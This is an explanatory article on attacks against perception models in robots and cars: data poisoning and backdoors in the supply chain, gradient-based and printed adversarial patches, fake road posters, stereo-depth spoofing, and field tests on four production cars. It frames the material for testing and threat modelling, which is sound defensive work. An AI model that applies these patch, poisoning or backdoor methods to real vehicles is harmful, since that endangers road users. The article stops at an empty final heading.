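# Adversarial robustness of perception models from training data to physical deployment

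## Who can tamper with a machine's perception before it is deployed?

Cars, delivery robots, drones and security cameras use trained models to find objects in sensor data and judge how far away they are. These models learn their behaviour from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an image that make a neural network misclassify it, and the field has grown quickly since. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts more than 11,354 papers on the subject posted between 2021 and July 2024. The best-known cases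 it lists include stop signs that a model mistook for speed-limit signs and autonomous vehicles that swerved into the oncoming lane.

Suppose a company is building a delivery robot that travels on pavements and crosses roads. The robot has a stop-sign detector because whether drivers at a junction face a stop sign affects when it can safely cross. Many people handle this detector before the first robot is deployed.

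### How a detector works and how it learns

A detector takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. It receives the image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. In the common convolutional design, the first layer slides small filters across the grid, and each filter gives a high number wherever a particular pattern appears, such as a vertical edge. Later layers filter the output of earlier ones, so their high numbers mark corners, then octagons and lettering. The network finally produces four numbers for a box's position and size, and one score for each class, at each of many candidate positions. Software discards the boxes that score below a threshold, and most designs keep only the highest-scoring box when several cover the same object.

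The rest of the robot might receive only a label, a confidence score and four coordinates for each detected object, such as a stop sign with a score of 0.93. If the threshold is 0.5, it receives nothing about a sign that scores 0.48.

The filters are made of numbers called weights or parameters, and a detector can have millions of them. Training sets them automatically. A program runs the model on labelled images and uses a loss function to measure how wrong each answer is. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the score the model gave the correct class, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. A detector's loss adds a penalty for misplaced boxes. The program then computes the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,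 then repeats the process with the next batch of images, many thousands of times.

In symbols, training looks for

w* = the w that minimises the sum of L(f_w(x), y) over all (x, y) in D

where x is an image, y its correct boxes, D the training set, f_w the detector with weights w, and L the loss. On the street, the robot computes f_w*(x) for each new camera frame.

### What an attacker can change

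An attacker can tamper with the input x, the training data D or the model f_w. An input deliberately altered at run time to make the model get it wrong is called an adversarial example. Attackers can also use the gradient to find these alterations. With the weights held fixed, it shows how the loss responds to each pixel, and therefore which pixels to change to make the answer worse. Tampering with D is called data poisoning, and tampering with the model means editing its weights, its structure or the code that trains it. Both poisoned data and edited models can carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

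NIST classifies attacks slightly differently. Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks on predictive models, which include detectors, into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Model tampering falls under poisoning because it also happens before deployment. Privacy attacks extract training data or the model's parameters, and they matter for the robot mainly because an attacker who has stolen the model can plan a better attack on it.

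| Family | The robot's case | NIST term and identifiers | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | A sticker on a stop sign | Evasion (NISTAML.022, .025) | What the deployed model receives |
| Data poisoning | Spoiled photographs or labels in a purchased dataset | Availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning (.012, .013, .021, .023, .024) | Part of the training data, with or without its labels |
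| Model tampering | Altered weights in a downloaded model | Model poisoning (.011, .026, .051) | The weights or the training code |

The taxonomy also sorts attacks by aim. An integrity attack makes the detector give the answer the attacker wants, such as that there is no sign at a junction. An availability attack makes it useless or too slow for everyone. Other agencies have adopted the taxonomy's identifiers. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, supply-chain guidance that New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) issued jointly with counterparts in Australia, Britain, the United States and elsewhere, cross-references its list of risks to them. NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the taxonomy on 9 November 2026 that concentrates on attacks on AI agents, and is taking comments until 18 December.

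### From street photographs to a finished robot

Apostol Vassilev said in Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) that "all models are vulnerable in all stages of their development, deployment, and use." The stop-sign detector has nine such stages, and at most of them the next party receives less information than the previous one had.

Tampering can begin during data collection. The company gets photographs from its own prototypes, a vendor and a public dataset, and anyone who controls one of these sources can add or alter images. Public datasets are a particular risk because many are lists of labels and links to pictures on other people's servers. Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attacker may be able to buy some of the linked web domains and put different pictures there. The company collects too many files for anyone to inspect them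 all. If the publisher supplied a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, the company can confirm that it has what the publisher released. NCSC-NZ points out that this check can't detect changes made before publication. If the company adds synthetic scenes to its photographs, the image generator is another possible source of tampered data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, argue that a single poisoned generator could contaminate many training examples for robots that were never exposed to the original attack.

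Contractors usually label the images, drawing a box around each sign and entering its class. An annotator can deliberately omit a box or label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and engineers who spot-check the labels can easily miss a small number of such changes. If 300 labels in a million are wrong, a random check of 1,000 has about a three-in-four chance of missing them all. Checking labels doesn't help against an attacker who alters only the photographs, because the annotators still label them correctly. Vassilev and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning and regard it as a realistic threat.

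Training from random weights takes a lot of data and computing time, so the company downloads a pretrained model from a public repository, a detector that someone else has trained on everyday objects. The uploader chose those weights, and the people who supplied the uploader's data influenced them. The company sees a large file of numbers, along with a description and an accuracy figure that both come from the uploader. Engineers can often audit open-source software for flaws, but they may not be able to audit weights in the same way, which is one reason NIST gives for concern about AI supply chains.

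The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further for a particular task on a smaller dataset, here the company's sign photographs. The company's engineers run it, perhaps on rented machines and with open-source libraries, and whoever controls that code has a surprising amount of influence over the model. Vassilev and colleagues cite research on Dropout Attack, which showed that an adversary who manipulates the random numbers used in training could lower a model's accuracy on selected classes. The next team to handle the model would still see that loss fell and overall accuracy rose during training.

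The robot's computer is small, so engineers compress the model. The usual method, quantisation, replaces 32-bit weights with 8-bit ones, which leaves 256 possible values. If the weights run from −1 to 1, rounding moves each one by up to about 0.004. According to the NIST report, such rounding can reduce a model's resistance to attack. The report also describes a language model that appeared benign at full precision and became harmful once quantised. This result may not carry over to detectors, but it is a good reason to test the compressed file as well as the original.

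A compiler, often from the chip's manufacturer, then converts the network into instructions for the robot's processor, merging some operations and replacing any that the chip lacks. The manufacturer also supplies drivers and firmware, which NCSC-NZ counts as additional attack surface. The compiled binary no longer looks much like a network. A practical check is to run the same images through the original network and the binary and compare the bounding boxes.

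The integration team connects the detector to a tracker, which links the detector's boxes across frames into one object, and to a planner, which decides whether the robot waits or crosses. The team also sets the score threshold and the number of frames a sign must persist before the planner reacts. A malicious or careless setting could hide stop signs from the planner even though the model was unchanged. People who work with the robot later mostly see where it goes and seldom see the boxes.

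Testers then run the detector on images that were not in its training data and drive the robot around a course. These tests catch cruder poisoning attacks, which reduce the model's overall accuracy. A backdoored model can pass them because it behaves normally on images without the trigger. Whoever assembles the test set can also influence the result. NCSC-NZ notes that a comparison with reference data is meaningless if somebody has poisoned the reference data too.

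At release, the company signs the software and sends it to the robots. An intruder in the update system could substitute another model, and the buyer, who has a machine and some documents, would have little to compare it with. Attackers can also tamper with training data after release if the company trains its next version on images from working robots, because anyone on the street can contribute to that data. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same vulnerability in industrial plants, where operators retrain their intrusion detectors on live data. An attacker can feed in false sensor signals during retraining so that a later, real attack goes unnoticed.

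### A sticker and a supplier

A company can't guard equally against all these people. To decide which of them to focus on, it needs a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

An attacker who wants robots to miss the stop sign at one junction, and who can only put a sticker on it, needs a sticker that works at different distances and angles and in changing light. This is a black-box attack, because the attacker does not know the detector's parameters. An attacker who could submit images to the model and see its answers would be in a stronger position. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods can fool image classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 such queries. A person standing at a junction gets almost no such feedback, so they have to design the sticker against a substitute model and rely on it also working against the real one,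 which is called transfer. Transfer may be easier if the company built its detector from a public pretrained model, because the attacker can download the same model. NIST calls such partial knowledge grey-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters.

The supplier who uploaded that pretrained model may want every robot built on it to ignore any stop sign that bears a certain mark. The supplier chose all the weights but does not know which photographs the company will use for fine-tuning or how much fine-tuning will change the model. The model also has to be accurate, or nobody will adopt it, and someone must still put the mark on a sign. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the data the model meets in use. But a backdoor could end up in the products of every company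 that downloaded the model, whereas a sticker alone affects only the robots that pass one junction.

A robot with a backdoored model and a robot with an untampered model fooled by a sticker might behave identically on the street, rolling past a marked sign as though it were not there. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering 58 attacks, sorts such cases by the first boundary the attacker crossed. A backdoor planted in training therefore belongs to the supply chain even when a visible object triggers it, while an attack that distorts what the camera records belongs to perception. This helps developers see where somebody could have stopped the attack. Verifying where a model came from does not reduce an untampered model's weakness to stickers, and a backdoor would stay in the weights even if every sign were cleaned.

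### Why run-time attacks are a problem for the developer

Although the sticker goes up after release, defending against it is partly the developer's job as well as the operator's. The sticker works only because of how the detector responds to certain patterns, and training settled that response months earlier. The developer also has the model's weights, which the person with the sticker lacks, and can use them to run the white-box search in advance. This means fixing what the attacker may change, looking for the most damaging change within that limit, and recording the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's aim is met. Vassilev and colleagues give this kind of worst-case testing as the main reason for studying white-box attacks, even though the assumptions behind such attacks are often unrealistic.

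A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a search that finds nothing may have been a poor search, and defences in this field have often held up only until someone attacked them harder. Even so, finding a weakness before release saves the most work. Adversarial training, one of the more promising remedies, changes the model's weights, and the new weights have to be compressed, converted and tested again before any robot can use them. NCSC-NZ accepts that operators can monitor and filter inputs after deployment, but it also wants resilience to unusual inputs built in earlier, in the supply chain.

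## How can an object be made to fool a detector?

A developer testing a stop-sign detector and a person designing a sticker to fool it both try to find a change to the image that makes the detector's answer worse. Researchers first worked out how to find changes that are spread over every pixel and too small to see. Such changes are of little use at a junction, where nobody can edit the robot's camera images, but the mathematics behind them also helps explain how printed stickers work.

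### Why tiny changes add up

A model much simpler than a detector could multiply each pixel value by a weight, add up the results, and report a "stop sign" if the total is above zero. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. In this example, the weights have an average size of 0.01, and some are positive and some negative. The attacker may change each value by at most 4/255, which is four brightness levels in an ordinary image file and hard to notice.

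To push the score down, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. All the changes then pull the same way, and the score moves by

150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 23.6

Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels itself out. Its typical effect grows with the square root of the number of values, so it moves the score by only about √150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255, or roughly 0.06. The chosen direction is nearly 400 times as effective, so a model can handle images from a grainy camera and still fail on one that looks clean. If ordinary images score between −10 and 10, a shift of 23.6 is enough to reverse any of those scores.

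Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that even a linear model is vulnerable if its input has enough pixels. The limit on how much each pixel can change is fixed, but the combined effect of the changes grows with the number of pixels. Earlier explanations had blamed the highly non-linear behaviour of neural networks. A deep network isn't linear, but it can behave almost linearly close to a given image, where the gradient has the same role as the weights in a linear model. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear account "currently generally accepted" but proposed a different one.

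### Searching with the gradient

An attack on a real network keeps the weights fixed and looks for a change to the image, δ, that makes the loss large:

find the δ that maximises L(f_w(x + δ), y), with every |δ_i| ≤ ε

Here ε is the most any pixel value may change, 4/255 in the example. Goodfellow and colleagues' own method takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a larger ε fools the model more often but may leave a more visible change.

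A single step would be the best possible one if the gradient stayed the same along the way. In a deep network it doesn't, so the usual test, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and checks the direction again each time:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Run the model and compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Move each value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
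4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the most damaging image.

With a limit of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, a pixel can reach its limit in four steps. Later steps mainly correct pixels whose best direction shifted as the other pixels changed. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as a speed-limit sign, replaces y with that answer and decreases the loss instead of increasing it.

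### From invisible noise to a printed patch

The person with the sticker can't change most of the image, but can use any printable colour inside the sticker. An adversarial patch is a pattern optimised under these limits. In the linear model, a patch that covers 3 per cent of the image controls about 4,516 values. Starting from mid-grey, it can move each value by 0.5, which changes the output by about 22.6 (4,516 × 0.01 × 0.5). This is almost the same as the effect of the invisible change to the whole image.

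The attacker designs the pattern once, however, and the camera then records it from many positions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by optimising for the average over a whole range of conditions, a method they named expectation over transformation:

find the P that minimises the average of S(f_w(R(x, P, t))) over scenes x and conditions t

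R renders the patch P into the scene x under the condition t, which fixes the distance, angle and lighting. S is the score the attacker wants to lower. In each round, the program draws a few conditions at random, renders the patch under each, averages the gradients and adjusts the patch's colours slightly. Details that help from one position but hurt from another tend to cancel out, leaving a pattern that works tolerably from most positions. Athalye and colleagues used this method to make a 3D-printed turtle. According to the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a classifier labelled it a rifle in most cases, even from different angles.

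In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) built three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes from photographs taken from many sides, then placed fixed patches in them so that they could check each patch from any viewpoint. Patches designed without expectation over transformation had almost no effect away from the one view they were made for. Nearly all the improvement came from simulating geometry (perspective, rotation and scale). Simulating only blur, noise and image compression left success close to zero at most distances and angles. Widening the range of simulated conditions helped up to a point, after which the gains became inconsistent.

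A patch against a detector also needs the right score S to minimise. If the patch suppresses only one candidate box, the detector can still find the object through a neighbouring box that scores above the threshold. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, therefore minimised the highest "objectness" score in the image. Objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely a box is to contain any object. They also penalised colours that printers reproduce badly and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

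Woo and Lee tested a patch on a car's roof and, separately, long strips on the ground around the car. In digital tests, the strips worked best, cutting the car's objectness score by up to 85.5 per cent. When the designs were printed and photographed from above, the roof patch worked best, leaving the car with between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal score. They attribute the reversal to the roof patch staying in view more consistently. An attacker or tester relying only on the digital results would have printed a less effective design. Adding simulated weather to the design process did not reliably help.

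### Hiding a real object and inventing a false one

An attack can lower the detector's scores so that it misses an object that is there, or raise them so that it reports one that isn't. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls these outcomes object vanishing and object fabrication, and treats a wrong label on a correctly located object as a separate case. Fabrication can also serve as an availability attack, because many false boxes slow the step that removes duplicates.

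To hide a stop sign, an attacker usually needs physical access to it, and the patch must keep every candidate box for the sign below the detection threshold for as long as the sign matters. To create a false obstacle, the attacker needs to push only one box above the threshold and can leave the object on open ground. A hidden sign causes the delivery robot to mispredict what drivers will do, while a false obstacle makes it stop or swerve unnecessarily.

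*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a fabrication attack called AdvRoad, which uses a two-by-four-metre poster that lies flat on the road and looks like road surface. One neural network generates posters from random numbers. A second network, trained on more than 2,000 patches of road cropped from drone photographs, checks whether each poster looks like real road. The first network learns to produce posters that pass this check and also make a detector report a vehicle where the poster lies. The program then adjusts the random numbers to strengthen the effect in a particular scene, keeping them within a fixed distance of their starting point so that the poster still looks like road.

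Wang and colleagues tested three detectors that estimate the 3D positions of objects from camera images alone. They ran each with two image-processing networks (ResNet50 and Swin-T) on driving scenes from the public nuScenes dataset. They made 2,000 attempts per detector with the poster 7 to 10 metres from the car, and counted a success when the detector placed an object within two metres of the poster's centre. For comparison, they used a random pattern and a flat photograph of a real vehicle.

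| Detector | Random pattern | Photograph of a vehicle | AdvRoad | AdvRoad, within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% | 23.3% |
| BEVDet, Swin-T | 1.7% | 25.7% | 60.2% | 28.8% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 17.7% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-T | 1.4% | 23.4% | 39.1% | 15.7% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% | 8.2% |
| BEVFormer, Swin-T | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% | 8.9% |

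On one detector, an ordinary photograph of a vehicle worked almost as well as the optimised AdvRoad poster, so part of the weakness is that the detector treats a flat picture as a solid object. AdvRoad's results also depend on tailoring the poster to the scene. On the first detector, posters straight from the generator succeeded in 23.4 per cent of attempts, against 62.6 per cent after tailoring. The tests also counted boxes with confidence scores as low as 0.1, so a vehicle with a stricter threshold would probably react to fewer of them.

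The disguise also makes the attack less effective. An earlier poster, optimised for effect alone, had a 91 per cent success rate against the first detector but looked garish and abstract. It was also easier to defend against. Further training on examples of that poster cut its success rate to below 2 per cent, while AdvRoad still succeeded about 20 per cent of the time after the same treatment.

For the physical tests, Wang and colleagues had to train a detector for their own camera, since 3D detectors of this kind depend on the camera's exact geometry. They printed the poster on cheap banner fabric. It produced a false object in 49.4 per cent of cases in sunlight (170 of 344), 28.3 per cent in shade and 19.5 per cent indoors. When the fabric was wrinkled, the rate was still surprisingly high, at 40.2 per cent. These rates are for single detections. Wang and colleagues point out that a driving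 system is likely to dismiss an object that appears in only one or two frames as sensor noise, so an attacker needs several successes in a row.

### Patches for an unknown detector

Researchers made every patch described so far using the target's weights. The person at the junction doesn't have them, so they have to optimise the patch against a substitute model and hope that it also fools the real detector. It often does to some extent, probably because models trained on similar photographs rely on similar features, so a pattern that disrupts one disrupts the others. But the optimisation doesn't favour these shared features. It exploits whatever lowers the substitute's score fastest, including quirks that the real detector may not have.

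A common remedy is to optimise one patch against several models at once by minimising a weighted sum of their losses, so that a quirk of one model counts for less. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (April 2026), Zhu, Zhou and colleagues did this with two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They adjusted the weights throughout the search so that neither model dominated, and they blanked out random parts of the patch so that its effect would not depend on one small region. They then tested the patch on a third detector, SSD, which they had not used to design it.

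Zhu and colleagues used mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors that runs from 0 to 100. Covering part of an object lowers this score whatever the cover looks like, so the fair comparison is with a plain grey patch. On COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, SSD scored 56.9 with grey patches and 32.1 with patches optimised without access to SSD. When Zhu and colleagues optimised a patch on YOLOv5 and SSD together, SSD's score fell to 21.0. Measured from the grey-patch score, the drop without access to SSD was roughly 70 per cent of the drop with access.

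That is a substantial effect, but it was measured on only one unseen detector, and all three detectors are older designs. Zhu and colleagues also tested printed patches on vehicles and people and report high success, but they show example pictures and give no success rates. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between versions of YOLO. Those versions share much of their architecture, so transfer between them is easier than transfer to an unrelated design. The result is still relevant to the delivery robot, because its developer may well have started from a public YOLO model.

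### What a simulator can hold still

Suppose a team compares two patches on the same stop sign by photographing one, then swapping it for the other and photographing that twenty minutes later. By then the sun has moved, a shadow has reached the pole and the camera has shifted a few centimetres. Any of these can change a detector's score, so the team can't be sure that a difference in score came from the patches.

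In a simulator, researchers can render the same scene twice with the same sun, weather and camera position, and change only the object's surface. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used the driving simulator CARLA in this way to test 23 published attacks on 48 detectors. The main tests covered ten kinds of weather, eight viewing directions, two camera heights, five distances and three locations. Including follow-up tests of single factors such as weather or distance, there were more than 8,000 evaluations, which is more than most groups could run outdoors.

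Lian and colleagues define attack success rate as the relative fall in recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. A rate of 20 per cent means that the detector missed a fifth of the objects it would otherwise have found. The most effective vehicle attack, a camouflage texture called ACTIVE, exceeded 70 per cent, but others never passed 20 per cent. Most attacks meant to hide people stayed below 20 per cent, and some had negative rates, meaning the detector found more of the people with the pattern than without it. Lian and colleagues suggest that the vehicle attacks did better because their designers had optimised them in three dimensions, while most of the attacks on person detectors were flat patches.

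The detectors also differed greatly in their resistance to the attacks. The YOLO series and a few other recent designs resisted most of them. A detector's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of its resistance.

For the stop-sign detector, the most relevant result comes from a smaller test of three older attacks on traffic signs. RP2, a 2018 attack that puts stickers on a road sign, lowered recall on all 48 detectors, but never by much. The largest fall was on YOLOv8, from 0.942 to 0.868. The other two attacks had little effect, and recall rose slightly on several detectors. RP2 was designed for sign classifiers, so this was a hard transfer test, and a patch made for one of these detectors could do far more damage. The result suggests that an old sticker design won't work on an arbitrary robot.

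These rates are much lower than those in the attacks' original papers. To find out why, Lian and colleagues removed rain, fog, night and long distances from the simulation, and they reproduced the published results almost exactly. The ACTIVE camouflage cut YOLOv7's detection score from 93 to 41, compared with 42 in the original paper. The earlier experiments were therefore sound, but they had tested the attacks in favourable conditions. PADetBench is also ageing, since its newest YOLO model dates from 2023 and attackers have had time to improve their methods.

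A simulator leaves out the printer, the real camera and the actual street. Yuan and Zhang measured how much this matters by attaching printed patches to seven real objects, three of them road signs, and photographing each from about 300 positions. The patches fooled an image classifier, whose weights they had, in 45.3 per cent of the photographs. Pasting a digitally warped copy of the patch into images of the same scenes, a common shortcut, gave a success rate of 51.7 per cent. The averages are close, but within one metre and at angles of 45 degrees or more, the shortcut gave 59.9 per cent, while the printed patches succeeded in only 0.19 per cent of photographs. A pasted copy keeps detail that a real surface loses when the camera sees it from the side.

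Yuan and Zhang's three-dimensional reconstructions did much better overall, with 46.0 per cent, and correctly predicted no success in those close, steep views. They were less accurate beyond three metres and nearly head-on, where they predicted 42.2 per cent and the real figure was 24.7 per cent. Most machines need to recognise a road sign from more than three metres away, so a developer would still want photographs of the printed patch at those ranges.

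### Attacks on the sensing process

A machine also has to know how far away things are, and many robots, drones and cars measure this with stereo cameras. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. For each point in the left image, software looks along the same row of the right image for the best match, and the sideways shift between the two positions gives the distance:

z = f × B / d

Here z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the lenses and d the shift, or disparity. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a gap of 0.12 metres, an object seven metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels. If the object has vertical stripes that repeat every four pixels, a shift of 8 or 16 pixels lines the stripes up just as well as the true 12. The software calculates a distance of 10.5 metres if it uses 8, and 5.25 metres if it uses 16.

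Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues showed in *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026) that an attacker can control this error quite finely with simple repeating patterns and no gradient search. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how manufacturers calibrate them, which both affect the match the software picks. On the ZED2, a popular commercial camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. They also tested another commercial camera, two hand-written matching algorithms, three trained depth models and a system that combines stereo with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The trained models had a similar weakness to the hand-written algorithms.

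A hand-written algorithm has no training data or learned weights, so better training data alone would not remove the cause, which lies in the matching. A model trained to do the same job can inherit it. The failure can also happen without an attacker. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) quotes Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, as saying that "these things can also happen naturally", and gives the stripes of a fence as an example. In a driving test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and half a second of it was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving system. The effect on whole vehicles needs more evidence than one such test.

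Not every repeating pattern works. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that a patch of simple repeated texture barely affected the trained model RAFT-Stereo, which put an object at 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. When they left regular gaps between the repeats in both directions, the estimate rose to 14.1 metres. A version with optimised texture and gaps also fooled an Intel RealSense camera. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested different models and chose their patterns differently, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But a developer who tries one striped board and sees no error has not ruled out the problem.

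Light can have a similar effect without a printed pattern. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes an attack that shines two projectors at a stereo camera. The software matches the glare from one projector in the left image with the glare from the other in the right image, and reports a nearby obstacle in empty air. For lidar, Wang and colleagues list studies in which researchers fired laser pulses at the sensor to add false objects or remove real ones, and others that used 3D-printed objects, shaped to hide a vehicle. They note that these attacks usually require laser diodes or an industrial-grade printer, which makes them harder to carry out in moving traffic than laying a poster on the road.

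## Does a fooled detector make the whole vehicle fail?

A detector that misses a stop sign has made a model-level error. This becomes a system-level failure if the vehicle then fails to stop at the junction or hits something. The vehicle's other software may correct the error or make it worse, but most researchers who publish attacks never test that software's effect.

In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers that ran a whole driving system and reported a system-level failure. They left out papers that reported no such failure, so their collection shows what can go wrong but not how often attacks fail.

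### Published attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test on real products in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tried three published sign-hiding attacks on four cars sold in the United States, all 2023 or 2024 models from top-selling brands. The attacks were RP2, the sticker attack that did little in PADetBench's simulations, and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. All three had already fooled detectors other than the ones used to design them.

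None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and checked that they performed about as well as the originals or better. They didn't know which detectors the cars used, so they made two versions of each attack, one optimised on YOLOv5 and one on Faster R-CNN. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs and one recognised both. That gave five recognition functions to attack with six patterns each, or 30 combinations.

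The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, on an empty rooftop car park in afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or just after passing a speed-limit sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two worked on all three passes, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, which still read attacked speed-limit signs correctly. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent reported in the original papers against unfamiliar detectors. The reported rates also poorly predicted which attack would work. FTE had a reported success rate of 89.8 per cent and had fooled a commercial vehicle in its designers' hands, but it failed on every car here. One version of RP2, which had a reported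 rate of only 18.9 per cent, fooled one car on every pass.

With only three passes per combination, an attack that works 40 per cent of the time would fail every pass in about one case in five, so one combination with no successes doesn't prove much. However, 84 failures in 84 passes make it unlikely that many of these attacks worked half the time. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the country in 2023. That seems high, because it counts all sales of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four. They also watched only the display, so the test doesn't show what a car that brakes for signs would have done.

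### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues suggest that much of the gap comes from spatial memorisation, their term for a design in which the car stores a detected sign's type and position until it has driven past. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present every time. Ordinary object trackers typically drop an object within three seconds.

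With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attacker who wants to create a false sign has to succeed only once. Suppose there are 20 such moments on the approach and the outcome of each is independent of the others. A patch that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time at each moment hides it for the whole approach with probability

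0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

A false sign that fools the detector only 10 per cent of the time at each moment gets into the memory with probability

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

The patch would look far better in a frame-by-frame test, but the false sign is about seven times as likely to fool the car.

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two metrics that researchers can calculate without buying a car:

SysHA = the product over all i of h_i^(d / nvt)

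SysAA = 1 − the product over all i of (1 − a_i)^(d / nvt)

SysHA estimates the success of a hiding attack, and SysAA estimates the success of an appearing attack, which creates a false sign. Both split the distance d from which the detector can normally see the sign into n equal bands. In band i, the hiding attack works in a fraction h_i of frames and the appearing attack in a fraction a_i. The car travels at speed v and needs to see a sign for a time t before storing it, so the exponent is the number of chances the car gets to store a sign in each band.

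They applied the hiding metric to printed stop signs over the last 30 metres, using detectors whose weights the attacker knew:

| Attack | Average share of frames with the sign hidden | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

On six detectors that the attacker had not seen, the average success rate fell from 39.1 per cent when counted by frames to 12.6 per cent when measured by SysHA. SIB also has an appearing version, which was about a third as effective as the hiding version when counted by frames and with the weights known. When memory was taken into account, the appearing version scored 87.6 per cent and the hiding version 45.1 per cent.

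These estimates depend heavily on t, and the parking test showed only that one second is enough. Wang and colleagues averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to one second and over three driving speeds. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15 per cent if the car needs a full second and about 2 per cent if it needs half a second. Speed also matters because a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and less than four seconds at 30 mph. The rooftop test therefore gave the cars about six times as many chances to see each sign as they would get in ordinary traffic, so the hiding attacks might have done somewhat better on a real road.

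Both metrics also assume that the moments are independent, but on a real approach they aren't. The same patch hangs in the same light throughout, so if it fails in one frame it will probably fail in the next. In the extreme case, a hiding patch works in every frame on nine approaches out of ten and in none on the tenth, so hiding succeeds 90 per cent of the time instead of 12. If a false sign's frames are linked in the same way, its success rate drops from 88 per cent to 10. However closely the moments are linked, a hiding attack can't succeed more often than it does at its weakest moment, and a false sign succeeds at least as often as it does at its strongest. RP2 hid the sign in only 10 per cent of frames between five and ten metres, so if the car can store a sign within that band, the attack will rarely work, however high its average success rate.

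Memory can't explain all the results on the four cars, because the car without it resisted every attack and the only car that any attack fooled had it. A simpler explanation for many of the failed attacks is that the patterns never fooled the cars' detectors. The cars' software is closed, so Wang and colleagues couldn't check this.

A company that builds a memory into its delivery robot also has to decide how many detections in a row the robot needs before it stores a sign. Requiring more detections makes the robot harder to fool with false signs but makes real signs easier to hide. The figures above assume that one detection is enough. If the robot needs three in a row, it stores the 10 per cent false sign only about 1.6 per cent of the time, but the 90 per cent patch hides a real sign about 98 per cent of the time.

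### A false sign that fooled two cars

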